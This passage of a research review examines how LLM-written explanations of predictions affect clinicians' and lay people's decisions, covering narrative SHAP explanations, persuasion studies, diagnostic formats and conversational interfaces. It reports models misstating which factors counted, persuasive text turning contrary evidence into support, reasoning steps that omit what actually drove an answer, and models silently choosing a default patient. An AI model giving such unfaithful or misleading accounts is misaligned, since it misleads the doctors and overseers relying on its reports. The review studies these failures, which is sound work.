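Even the mechanical part of the check would catch real errors. Cedro and Martens print several explanations of a model's prediction that a 22-year-old loan applicant was a good credit risk. According to SHAP, the size of the loan counted against her and her age was the strongest point in her favour. One explanation described her age as a possible concern outweighed by other positive signals, and suggested that asking for a large loan might show confidence in repaying it. Another got her age right but said that renting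 counted against her, when it had counted slightly in her favour. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, wrote both. They read well, and a loan officer without the SHAP attributions would have no reason to doubt them.

### Convincing, understandable and useful are different things

One of the two faulty explanations came from XAIStories and the other from a variant of Explingo, two of the best-known systems of this kind. Explingo, which Zytek and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses one LLM, the narrator, to write the explanation and another to score it for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. The original narrator works from a few handwritten examples. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports that its output scored especially well on accuracy and completeness, and sometimes less well on conciseness. The explanation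 that miscounted the applicant's renting came from a version that Cedro and Martens had made more story-like, so it is not evidence that the original makes the same errors.

XAIStories, by Martens and colleagues (2025), also uses an LLM to turn technical explanations into narratives. Marusich and colleagues report that general users found the narratives more convincing than SHAP output alone in 93% of cases. For counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change to alter the prediction, the figure was 90%. Users who read the SHAP narratives also did much better on objective questions about how the model reached its prediction. But the narratives did not change how often users' decisions agreed with the AI's.

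The result on understanding is the best argument for prose because it rests on a test rather than a rating, and people often think they understand an explanation when they don't. Rago and colleagues tested this with 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, none of them practising clinicians, using a tool that estimates cancer risk for patients of UK general practitioners. Each person compared a SHAP chart with Occlusion-1 results, shown to some as a chart and to others as a list of sentences. On a scale from 0 to 10, the public rated their understanding of the text at 6.6 and of the SHAP chart at 5.6, while the students gave ratings of 6.7 and 6.2.

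The researchers then asked participants which of four descriptions correctly defined the percentages they had seen. Accuracy was close to chance, except that the students did somewhat better than chance on Occlusion-1. It did not clearly differ between the two methods. Participants found the text clearer, but most still misread its numbers. The comparison with SHAP also varied both the explanation method and the format. When the method was the same, the public found text clearer than a chart, and the students showed no preference.

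### Measuring how story-like an explanation is

Cedro and Martens argue that most written explanations are effectively lists, such as "The most important feature is credit amount. The second most important feature is age." They want explanations to have a continuous structure, show cause and effect, and use fluent language and varied vocabulary. They call these qualities narrativity and propose seven automatic measures of them.

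The simplest of the seven shuffles an explanation's sentences. It uses perplexity, a measure of how hard a language model finds it to predict a text, and calculates how much shuffling increases it:

(perplexity when shuffled − perplexity in order) / perplexity in order

Shuffling should raise perplexity only a little for a list and more for a story. In the worked example, perplexity rose from 15.10 to 22.89 for a story (a score of 0.52) and from 4.65 to 6.49 for a list (0.40). Most of the other measures combine how quickly a text becomes predictable with a count of some feature, such as verbs or linking words.

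Cedro and Martens trained models on six datasets, two of them medical (stroke and diabetes), and compared seven ways of explaining 30 predictions from each. The evaluation involved no human participants. XAIStories and its variant had the best average ranks, and fixed templates were among the worst. Adding explicit storytelling rules made Explingo's output more story-like but barely changed that of XAIStories, which was already instructed to write a narrative.

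The ranking is less reliable than it looks. Two of the seven methods write only one sentence, so most of the new measures could not be applied to them, and Cedro and Martens ranked them last on those measures. When they split a template into several sentences, it still differed significantly from any of the multi-sentence LLM methods on only one of the seven measures, which combines fluency and variety. With only six datasets, the test may have missed real differences.

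The measures do not test whether the story is true, which is a bigger concern for medicine. One gives higher scores for phrases such as "as a result" and "due to", whether or not anything supports the causal link. The storytelling rules also require the LLM to identify "underlying cause-effect mechanisms", although SHAP supplies none beyond the arithmetic of the model. XAIStories produced the explanation that got the applicant's age backwards, and it still scored highest for narrativity. Cedro and Martens did show that older measures have a similar weakness. They wrote a deliberately empty paragraph that matched a real explanation on several of those measures.

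### What persuasive explanations did to decisions

Marusich and colleagues directly tested whether narratives improve decisions. They recruited 320 adults through the research website Prolific and did not select them for medical training. Half judged whether a person earned more than about $108,000 a year, and half judged whether a secondary school student would pass a course. GPT-4o, which the researchers used in March 2025, both made the predictions and wrote the explanations. The study did not use SHAP values, so there was no separate calculation to check the stories against.

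Each participant saw the AI's prediction and a table of facts about a person. One group received nothing more. The other groups also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive, or extreme style. For the extreme version, the researchers had requested propaganda with logical fallacies. After six practice cases, everyone judged 20 more, rated their confidence each time, and then learned the right answer. The AI was right in about 68% of the student cases and 74% of the income cases.

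Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, although the researchers had predicted that it would fall as persuasion increased. Explanations also didn't make people's confidence a better guide to whether they were right. But people followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. They may also have followed it more often with the persuasive explanation, though that difference was not significant. The extreme version had less effect, possibly because people found it ridiculous.

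Accuracy stayed flat because people followed the AI more both when it was right and when it was wrong. If an explanation raises agreement by 5 percentage points in both cases and the AI is right 70% of the time, average accuracy rises by only 2 points (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5), which an experiment of this size could easily miss. Marusich and colleagues found that agreement with wrong predictions rose as much as agreement with right ones, and in some cases more, but this analysis was exploratory and needs confirming. Of the people who saw only the prediction, 30% were more accurate than the AI, compared with 23% of those who read the persuasive version, but this difference was not statistically significant and also needs confirming.

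One of GPT-4o's explanations shows how a story can mislead without a false statement. A manager in the income task worked only 28 hours a week, which would normally suggest lower pay. The persuasive text suggested that her short hours could mean a high hourly wage, turning evidence against the prediction into evidence for it. An LLM defending the 30% prediction for Mrs Ellis could do the same with her cough, which lowers her risk by 3 points in the full model. It could add that clots in the lung often cause coughing.

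It is unclear how far the results apply to doctors. Doctors can use their knowledge to resist a bad argument, but unlike these participants, they rarely learn the right answer within seconds. The researchers found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 produced texts with a similar pattern of persuasiveness, but they did not test those texts on people.

### How clinicians responded to explanations

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested how 63 practising surgeons and physicians responded to AI advice on prescribing blood products. They received the advice alone, with SHAP, or with both SHAP and a clinical explanation. They accepted the advice most when it included the clinical explanation. Average scores on a usability questionnaire rose from 60 out of 100 for the advice alone to 69 with SHAP and 73 with both. Clinicians who trusted the system more, or were more satisfied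 with it, also tended to accept more of its advice.

This is the strongest evidence that explanations in clinical language affect what doctors do, but measuring acceptance, like measuring adherence, does not show whether the advice they followed was right or wrong. The clinical explanation was also added to the SHAP results, so its effect may come from the extra medical content rather than the prose.

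Clinicians' opinions are a weak substitute for such behavioural evidence. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports written by an LLM from SHAP values increased their trust in a heart-rhythm model, but the cardiologists only rated the reports and did not make diagnoses in the survey. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a study of prescribing for sepsis, doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and these ratings did not correlate with how closely they followed the AI. Explanations don't always improve opinions either. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found no significant change in satisfaction, trust or understanding when health professionals received explanations with a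 model's output.

Interviews and observation are more informative about what clinicians want. Many want to compare the AI's judgement with their own and have little interest in the algorithm. In two studies covered by the scoping review *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, clinicians said they wanted to understand the output, not the model. *Understanding and Predicting Cognitive Improvement of Young Adults in Ischemic Stroke Rehabilitation* cites earlier work in which clinicians considered it critical to be told which inputs were most influential, because this let them compare the model's reasoning with their own.

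*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) follows, over 18 months, developers at a Norwegian hospital who had built a model to predict cerebral palsy from three-minute videos of infants. The developers assumed clinicians would want a technical explanation, but when asked, the clinicians could not say what they needed. So the team showed them predictions without explanations and waited for questions. When the model predicted a 1% risk for an infant but the clinicians were slightly worried, one asked to see what the model had detected in the video.

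The team responded with a graph of the predicted risk for every five seconds of video, which let the clinicians replay the suspicious moments and judge for themselves. For another infant, the model predicted a 76% risk, but the clinicians had concluded that the risk was low. They watched the video again and did a further assessment. They still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to monitor the child more closely. The study involved three clinicians and nine infants, and it did not test whether the graph made diagnoses more accurate. Still, it is a useful counterexample to the idea that people need a story, because the clinicians could examine the evidence and explain it themselves.

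Doctors can understand a written explanation of a prediction but still not explain the case that way themselves. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) asked eight epilepsy physicians to diagnose ten real patients who had lost consciousness. The physicians first explained their own diagnoses, then rated explanations that a program had written from templates. They found sentences of the form "because the patient has A and B, the diagnosis is probably X" fairly clear and plausible, but most would not have used them with a colleague. The physicians' own explanations often described the case as typical of a disease or ruled out the alternatives. In interviews, they said they had no information on how reliable the predictions and explanations were, and objected that every case got the same kind of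 argument.

Those explanations could also hide signs that the model was relying on something irrelevant. If one of the model's two most important inputs was not on the medical experts' list of relevant findings for the diagnosis, the program replaced it with a less important input that was. The text then made more sense to a doctor, but it was of little use for finding out when the model conflicted with medical knowledge.

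### Using prose without hiding the numbers

The case for prose explanations is strongest for clinicians who can't use the alternatives. *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life*, which describes a tool for the nerve disease ALS, concludes that clinicians may not understand SHAP values well enough without a verbal explanation. Clinicians should not have to learn the game theory behind these values to see which inputs mattered most to a prediction. Prose can also combine several inputs, such as recent surgery and signs of strain on the heart and lungs, into one clinical idea, where a chart would show them as separate bars.

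But most of that benefit comes from plain language and doesn't require a story. The faithful account of Mrs Ellis's risk is easy to read and has no causal chain. People tend to find a causal chain convincing, but it also introduces the unsupported claims. Narratives increased agreement with wrong predictions in Marusich and colleagues' experiment, so developers of medical tools should probably use the plain account, though it is duller, until somebody shows that clinicians make better decisions with a story.

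A short text with the attributions beside it would let a doctor check one against the other. Some of the clinicians in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study of cardiovascular professionals, wanted a similar arrangement, with a SHAP chart by default and more detail on request. Findings that lower the risk should have their own sentence in the text, so that Mrs Ellis's cough still counts against embolism. The text should also include the model's reliability, which SHAP values don't show, because they add up to 30% however accurate the model is. A sentence such as "of 100 past patients with a score near 30%, 22 had an embolism" would show the doctor that the model tends to overestimate, and a program can fill in those figures from the model's test results without an LLM.

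## A bare diagnosis, a list, or step-by-step reasoning

When a doctor asks an LLM for a diagnosis, the same model usually supplies both the answer and the reasons, whereas a risk score comes from a separate model and is explained afterwards. The wording of the doctor's request can change both the answer and the reasons. For Mrs Ellis, the LLM might reply with little more than "pulmonary embolism", rank five diseases with pneumonia second, or set out the reasons leading to its diagnosis step by step, which AI researchers call chain-of-thought. Medical schools teach the list as a guard against premature closure. AI developers often prefer step-by-step reasoning because asking a model to work through a problem tends to improve its answers.

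### One model's advice in three formats

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared the three formats in a randomised experiment with 101 US radiologists, who averaged nearly 14 years' experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a series of diagnostic puzzles. Each case had about 55 words of history and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis instead of choosing from options. A control group of 24 had no AI help. The others saw advice from a February 2024 version of GPT-4, with its mistakes left in. Of these, 24 saw a bare diagnosis, 30 saw a ranked list of five with a short reason for each, and 23 saw a step-by-step explanation.

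In one case, a 59-year-old woman had pain in an eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and many more in her liver, lymph nodes and spine. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye. The diagnosis in the step-by-step advice was metastatic melanoma of the eye, with a note that long-standing blindness suggested an old problem there. The bare diagnosis was metastatic cancer, probably from the eye and possibly a melanoma. The five-item list began with "metastatic carcinoma" and did not include melanoma.

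| | Bare diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of the advice | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |
| Cases GPT-4 got right | 75% | 65% (first item) | 80% |
| Gain over the control group, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| Adherence when GPT-4 was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
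| Adherence when GPT-4 was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The adherence figures are ranges because the researchers separated cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct from those where it wasn't. Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the controls. It also beat the bare-diagnosis group by 7.2 percentage points (0.3 to 14.2) and the list group by 9.7 (3.2 to 16.3). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. But the "bare" diagnosis was 63 words long and usually came with a sentence or two restating the case, so the experiment compared a short explanation with a long one.

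### Better reasoning or just better answers?

The advice given to the three groups differed in accuracy as well as form. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out steps, in 15 when it gave a bare diagnosis, and in 13 when it made a list, counting only the first item. The earlier formula for average accuracy shows roughly how much this could matter. Suppose radiologists reach the right diagnosis in 90% of cases when the AI is right, which is close to what happened, and in 30% when it is wrong, which is a guess. One extra right answer in 20 then raises their average by 3 points, and three extra right answers raise it by 9. On those assumptions, better answers would account for nearly all of step-by-step reasoning's 9.7-point advantage over the list and a bit less than half of its 7.2-point advantage over the bare diagnosis.

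The one-case difference between step-by-step reasoning and the bare diagnosis may be due to chance. GPT-4 was running at a setting that makes its output partly random, so a second run could have reversed the order.

Spitzer and colleagues checked for this problem in two ways, with different results. They first adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The step-by-step group's odds of a right answer were still about 1.7 times those of the bare-diagnosis group and 2.8 times those of the list group. But this adjustment treats all wrong advice alike, and some wrong diagnoses are much more tempting than others.

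The second check included only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. The published percentages fit a subset of eight cases. Radiologists were right 95.8% of the time with the list, 94.0% with the steps, 89.6% with the bare diagnosis and 77.6% without AI, and the steps had no significant advantage. Spitzer and colleagues fairly object that this check excludes the cases in which AI support made the most difference. The scores are also so high that GPT-4 must have been right in nearly all eight cases, so they show almost nothing about how radiologists handled its errors.

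The adherence figures raise a more basic doubt about the proposed mechanism. If the steps helped radiologists catch mistakes, radiologists who saw them should have followed a smaller share of wrong diagnoses than those who saw the bare diagnosis. The shares were about the same, 30% with the steps and 25–31% with the bare diagnosis. The list group was the outlier, so the experiment is better evidence that something went wrong with lists than that the steps exposed errors.

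Other checks mostly supported the gain over the control group but gave weaker support to the differences between formats. When the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience, IT skills and similar factors, the gain from step-by-step text over no AI rose to 15.1 points. But the advantage of step-by-step text over the bare diagnosis was then only borderline, at 7.0 points (−0.9 to 14.9), and its advantage over the list was not significant. (The article prints the 7.0 figure for two different comparisons, so one may be a mistake.) When the researchers instead adjusted for decision time and for the length of the advice and of the answers, the gain over no AI shrank to 4.6 points, and the list group fell 4.8 points below the controls. Those numbers are hard to interpret because the format largely determines the length of the advice. The main result held when the researchers gave credit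 for partly correct answers, limited the influence of extreme scores, or allowed for the type of scan and the part of the body.

A hospital using this version of GPT-4 and these three prompts would therefore have a reason to choose the step-by-step prompt. It would not know whether its radiologists were benefiting from the reasoning or from slightly better answers. The ranking also may not hold for a 2026 model, whose accuracy may barely depend on the format.

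### Why a list might mislead

Radiologists given a list were the most likely to follow GPT-4 when it was wrong, even though a differential diagnosis is supposed to keep a doctor's mind open. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options creates an illusion of completeness. They draw on Baruch Fischhoff's research, in which people judged the completeness of fault trees, diagrams that branch into the possible causes of a failure. A doctor who reads five diseases may feel that the list covers every possibility and stop thinking of a sixth. LMU München adds in *Medizinische Diagnosen*, its press release about the experiment, that this could matter most in rare or complex cases. The woman with the painful eye illustrates the problem, since melanoma was not on her list.

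The illusion can't be the whole explanation. The right diagnosis was first on the list in 13 cases, second in three and missing in four. (The third, fourth and fifth items were never right, so a list of two would have been just as useful.) If every radiologist in the list group had followed the wrong first item in all four cases where the right diagnosis was missing, and in no others, adherence across the seven cases with a wrong first item would have been 57%. It was at least 63%. So some radiologists must have chosen a wrong first item when the right diagnosis was directly below it, seemingly because they anchored on the top of the list.

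The difference in adherence may also come from the mistakes themselves. GPT-4's lists were wrong in more cases than its other formats, so the adherence figures don't compare reactions to the same mistakes. "Metastatic carcinoma" is close to correct for a woman who does have metastatic cancer, and some radiologists might have given that answer without GPT-4's help. Spitzer and colleagues did not vary the number of items in the lists, which would have been the obvious test of their idea. A better experiment would put the same wrong diagnosis in all three formats and try lists of two and five items.

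They acknowledge that lists may suit a more accurate model. That is probably right on average, but the patients the model misdiagnoses would be no safer.

### Text and highlights on chest X-rays

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, avoided the problem of unequal advice by using the same image model in every condition. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, the AI named one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. Each person saw 20 X-rays in each of four conditions: the finding alone, the finding with a saliency map (a heat map of the areas that most influenced the model's output), the finding with a short written explanation, and the finding with both. The researchers chose the images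 so that the AI was right 70% of the time, and told participants that each condition used a different AI.

Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, participants with text alone were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with the heat map and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, participants with text alone did best. Both differences arose because people agreed with the AI more often when it came with text (67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions). Marusich and colleagues found the same pattern in lay people.

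Participants did not realise that the text was misleading them. They ranked it as their favourite format and thought the version with heat maps was less accurate, though both used the same model. They also spent longer on each image with text (43 seconds) than with the finding alone (36 seconds).

Kayser and colleagues asked three radiologists to rate the factual accuracy of every explanation, whatever they thought of the diagnosis. An explanation can be largely true when the diagnosis is false. For example, if an AI wrote of Mrs Ellis's X-ray, "faint shadow at the base of one lung, consistent with pneumonia", the shadow would be real and the wording reasonable. The dangerous explanations were the largely true ones given for false diagnoses. Participants who read them were about 10% more likely to agree with a wrong AI than participants who had no explanation. So checking each fact in an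 explanation is not enough, because a true fact may fit a rival diagnosis equally well.

Combining text with a heat map helped most when a right diagnosis came with a good explanation or a wrong diagnosis came with a poor one. In those cases, participants were 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation and 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone. A likely reason is that the heat map showed them where to look. It is hard to check a sentence about a shadow if you can't find the shadow. If the text describes the lung but the heat map highlights the shoulder, the mismatch makes the error easier to spot.

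The text in this experiment came from a small model trained on sentences from radiology reports. Those sentences had a radiologist's tone and were much shorter than GPT-4's 189 words of numbered findings, so the result may not apply to a modern LLM's longer explanations.

### Lay people and primary care physicians

The most direct comparison of experts with non-experts comes from dermatology. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments. The figures here are from the preprint, and *Nature Medicine* published a later version in August 2026. In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. In the second, 153 primary care physicians typed up to three diagnoses for each photograph, and the photographs covered many skin diseases. Every participant saw 12 images and got one form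 of AI help. Some got only a prediction with a confidence figure, while others also got a heat map, a set of similar images, or an explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could read images.

Lay people's accuracy improved most with the written explanation, rising by 7.7 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone. The explanation raised their accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right, compared with 8.6 for the prediction alone. But it also did the most harm when the AI was wrong, lowering accuracy by 21.1 points, compared with 14.6. Accuracy still rose on average because the AI was right in 10 of the 12 images.

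Two accounts of the physicians' results seem to disagree, though the preprint's numbers are compatible with both. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone and that LLM explanations helped them least. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* emphasises that physicians' accuracy held steady when bad advice came with a convincing rationale. In the preprint, physicians without AI put the right disease first in 11.5% of cases. With AI and a written explanation, they scored 17.7 points higher than without AI. That gain was 8.1 points smaller than the gain from the prediction alone, but the confidence interval ran from 20.7 points smaller to 4.4 points larger, so it is unclear whether the explanation held physicians back.

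The physicians' steady accuracy also may not show that expertise protected them. They were right only 11.5% of the time, so they had very little accuracy to lose. If they did about that poorly on the images the AI got wrong, following the AI every time could have lowered their accuracy on those images by only about 11 points. The lay people started at roughly 70% on a choice between two options, so their accuracy could drop much more. The physicians may have resisted bad advice, or they may have been wrong even without it.

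Xu and colleagues gave 320 medical students the same task as the physicians, so this comparison doesn't mix a two-way choice with an open question. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. By one measure, the share of "deferential" participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students. But that measure counts anyone who got nothing right when the AI was wrong, including people who ignored the AI and didn't know the answer. The share who typed the AI's own wrong answer would have been better evidence of deference.

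The text had one clear benefit for physicians. Their confidence tracked their accuracy fairly well with it (a correlation of 0.49) but hardly at all without AI (0.08). A doctor who can tell when she might be wrong can order another test or call a colleague, so this could matter more than a few points of accuracy.

Xu and colleagues also had half the participants commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, while the other half saw the AI's first. After both rounds, final accuracy was the same for the two groups, but more physicians were deferential when the AI went first. The increase was largest for the written explanation, at 19 points. Each combination of format and order had only about 19 physicians, so the size of that increase is very uncertain. Still, it makes sense that an argument is harder to resist before you have one of your own. According to Zewe, the researchers suggest asking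 users for a hypothesis first and then using the AI to raise other possibilities.

### What experience changes

Two studies by Jiyoung Song's group in Seoul looked at expertise within chest imaging. The first appeared in *Radiology* in August 2026. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that good LLM rationales made readers more likely to accept correct advice but could also lead them to rely on incorrect suggestions. Song's team wrote that expertise "may serve as a safeguard against persuasive but incorrect rationales". Xu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about skin disease, but the readers in Song's study all read scans for a living.

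In the second study, *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model–Augmented Diagnostic Reasoning in Thoracic Imaging*, the LLM ranked possible diagnoses from a reader's description of the findings, without access to the scan. A summary on the medical education site Omnicuris reports no significant gain in accuracy for experienced thoracic radiologists. Another, by OC Academy, says that experts wrote clearer and more detailed descriptions, which led the model to produce better lists. AJR (2026), the journal that published the study, introduces it in a podcast episode with a warning that LLMs can help or hinder diagnosis.

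Under this arrangement, the people who write the best input need the output least. A trainee who misses a small nodule leaves it out of the description, and the LLM then reasons fluently as if the patient had no nodule. Better prose from the model can't correct the omission, and the trainee is the reader most likely to find that prose convincing.

Clinicians who need more help often benefit more from it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an earlier experiment, led by Susanne Gaube, in which internal medicine and emergency physicians read chest X-rays significantly better with AI annotations on the image, while radiologists improved only slightly. Yet specialists can gain from explanations too. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists reached a balanced accuracy (the average of their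 accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles) of 79.9% with plain AI and 82.7% with explanations. With explanations, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, describes a system that pairs text with regions of the image, so a dermatologist can see which patch of skin a phrase refers to.

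The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment were also experts, and even those working on cases from their own speciality gained about 13 points with the step-by-step text compared with no AI. Part of that gain probably comes from the Image Challenge cases, which are chosen to puzzle doctors and make even an expert in some ways a beginner. A thoracic radiologist reading ordinary chest scans has much less to learn from an LLM.

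### Reasons given and reasons used

Step-by-step text does not necessarily show how the model reached its answer. Kayser and colleagues distinguish three qualities of an explanation. It is correct if its medical content is true, plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer. Suppose an LLM diagnoses an embolism in Mrs Ellis "because she had surgery three weeks ago and has a fast pulse and low oxygen". This explanation is correct and plausible, but it would be unfaithful if the model had really responded to something else, for instance that written cases mentioning a knee replacement nearly always turn out to be about clots.

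Several explanations in these experiments could not have been records of the model's reasoning, because they were written after the prediction was made. In Xu and colleagues' study, a separate image model made the prediction and GPT-4V then wrote an argument for it. In Kayser and colleagues' study, the text generator received the predicted finding and wrote a sentence to fit it.

In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 wrote both the diagnosis and the reasons for it, but the step-by-step example they print opens with the diagnosis. An LLM produces text one piece at a time, each depending on what came before, so reasons that follow the diagnosis can't have led to it. In a step headed "Pathological Confirmation", GPT-4 also noted that surgeons had removed the patient's eye partly to get tissue for a diagnosis. The case gave no result from that tissue, so the diagnosis was unconfirmed,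 but a hurried reader could easily take the heading to mean otherwise.

Developers can ask a model to write its steps before its answer. The answer then depends on the steps, but they may still leave out something that influenced it. Researchers outside medicine have tested this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that points to one of the options. Models often switch to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in their steps. The problem persists in newer models trained to reason at length before answering. Spitzer and colleagues argue that the steps work by making the reasoning transparent, but they acknowledge in their limitations that other researchers have found explanations to be unfaithful and of little help in verifying how a model reasons.

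An unfaithful explanation can still be useful, because an argument can be good whatever produced it. If the explanation mentions a swollen calf, the doctor can examine the calf, and what she finds is evidence for or against a clot regardless of why the model mentioned it. She can use the explanation as a list of things to check, but not to judge whether the model is trustworthy. If a model reaches the right answer for a bad reason but gives a good reason in its explanation, it will seem sound until the bad reason leads to a wrong answer for another patient.

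The list of things to check will also favour the model's diagnosis, because a model that has given a diagnosis tends to produce support for it. Xu and colleagues describe a harmless mole that the image model had labelled as melanoma. GPT-4V then wrote that the two halves of the mole did not match, which is a standard warning sign. They found that such explanations rarely included invented signs, but often relied on signs that were only partly present or hard to see. They also note that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone.

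### When a reader can check the text

The studies conflict less when we consider the reader's task. Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists had to think of the disease themselves, and a long argument that named a disease and connected it to the findings could bring it to mind. Kayser and colleagues' participants were given the finding and had to accept or reject it, so the text could only make it more or less convincing. Xu and colleagues' lay participants were in a similar position. The physicians in that study faced an open question, and the AI's effect on them seems to have come from the name of the disease, with no sign that an explanation added to it.

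The second difference is whether the reader could check what the text said. In the printed example about the woman's eye, nearly every finding GPT-4 cited was in the short case history, so radiologists could confirm it in seconds and then use their training to judge whether the findings pointed to melanoma. A lay person who reads that a mole has an irregular border can look at the border, but does not know how irregular a harmless mole's border can be. Kayser and colleagues' participants were somewhere in between. They knew what a shadow on the lung meant but could not always be sure they were seeing one, and they did better when a heat map showed the place the text described.

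This account fits the results, but it was partly devised afterwards to fit them, and nobody has tested it directly. The experiments used different models, tasks and measures, and none varied how easily the reader could check the text. Researchers could test this by giving radiologists and other doctors the same right and wrong diagnoses and randomly adding an explanation that either points to places on the scan or makes general claims about the disease. If ease of checking is what matters, explanations that point to the scan should help both groups reject wrong diagnoses, while general ones should help only the radiologists, if anyone.

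Until then, Kayser and colleagues' finding deserves the most weight, because they held the quality of the advice constant. They found that fluent text by itself makes readers with moderate training agree more, including when they shouldn't. The claim that step-by-step text helps specialists catch errors may be right, but it rests on one experiment in which the advice differed between groups.

A useful explanation for Mrs Ellis's doctor would consist mostly of things she could confirm at the bedside or on a screen, and it would include what doesn't fit the diagnosis. She can check "Surgery three weeks ago" against the record. A radiologist can assess the claim "The shadow could be lung tissue damaged by a clot", but a junior doctor probably can't. An explanation that supports embolism is most likely to omit the sentence "Pneumonia would also explain the cough, the temperature and the shadow."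 None of this would show whether the operation influenced the model's answer. To find that out, the doctor would have to remove the operation from the case and ask again.

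## Questioning a model in conversation or on a dashboard

The doctor could ask an LLM what Mrs Ellis's risk would be without the operation, or get the same figure by switching "recent operation" to "no" on a dashboard, a screen of charts and controls. Both can use the same prediction model and explanation methods, so researchers can hold the information constant and test the effect of the conversation alone.

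Conversation lets a doctor ask a question without knowing which chart answers it. On a dashboard, a doctor who wants to know why Mrs Ellis's risk is high may not realise that she needs the SHAP chart rather than the one beside it, which shows how risk changes with pulse across all patients. But in conversation she learns only what she thinks to ask, and a fluent reply may make her agree too easily.

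### How a question becomes an answer

A doctor might type, "Why is this patient high risk?" Samimi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) found in *Visual-Conversational Interface for Evidence-Based Explanation of Diabetes Risk Prediction* that requests to explain the model's assessment were the most common type, making up 30% of the questions health professionals asked their system.

The software first has to interpret the request. It usually works out who "this patient" is from earlier in the conversation. "Why" is harder, because it could mean which facts raised the figure, what would have to change to lower it, or what is happening in the patient's body. A prediction model has no information about the last of these. The software then chooses an analysis, such as SHAP for the first meaning or a search for the smallest change that would lower the figure for the second. Next it runs the analysis.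 SHAP, for example, gives the attributions for her operation, pulse, oxygen and cough. Finally, it shows the result as a chart, table or paragraph. A mistake in the first two steps is hard to notice, because the software then correctly calculates the answer to a different question.

TalkToModel, which Slack and colleagues introduced in 2023, handles the first two steps with a small language model trained on example questions, each paired with a formal command. It would turn the doctor's question into something like "select patient 42, then rank the inputs". Samimi and colleagues report that this works only for questions similar to the training examples. When the wording was unfamiliar, the system either returned something irrelevant or replied that it did not understand.

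Newer systems use function calling. Developers give a general-purpose LLM a list of functions, describing when to use each one and what details it needs, and the LLM picks a function and fills in the details. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) describe such a system, with 20 functions for a model that predicts heart disease. They tested six recent LLMs on 343 requests, some of which needed no function, and each LLM handled between 72% and 90% correctly. They cite a best figure of 76.8% for TalkToModel's parser, but it was tested on different questions, so the two results don't show how much the newer method improves on the older one.

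Function calling needs no special training, but its errors can look like normal answers. A reply such as "I did not understand your question" is annoying but safer. When the user didn't specify a patient, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash sometimes used patient 0 or patient 1 without saying so, so a doctor could read an accurate explanation of the wrong patient's risk. On 15 test requests that conflicted with the earlier conversation, the best model responded correctly 87% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which Barbu and colleagues later used in their user study, did so 13% of the time. Some models also treated questions about treatment as requests for data and ran several unrequested explanations.

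In the last step, an LLM that receives the SHAP values and puts them into words can misstate whether a factor raised or lowered the prediction, or invent a cause, as the LLMs that wrote stories about loan applicants did. Barbu and colleagues prevent this by never returning the results to the LLM. The LLM writes a sentence about what it is going to do, and a fixed template then displays the numbers. This also keeps the patient's stored record away from the company that runs the LLM. But the LLM can't tailor the answer to the question, and one participant who asked for the single most important factor complained of getting a ranked table.

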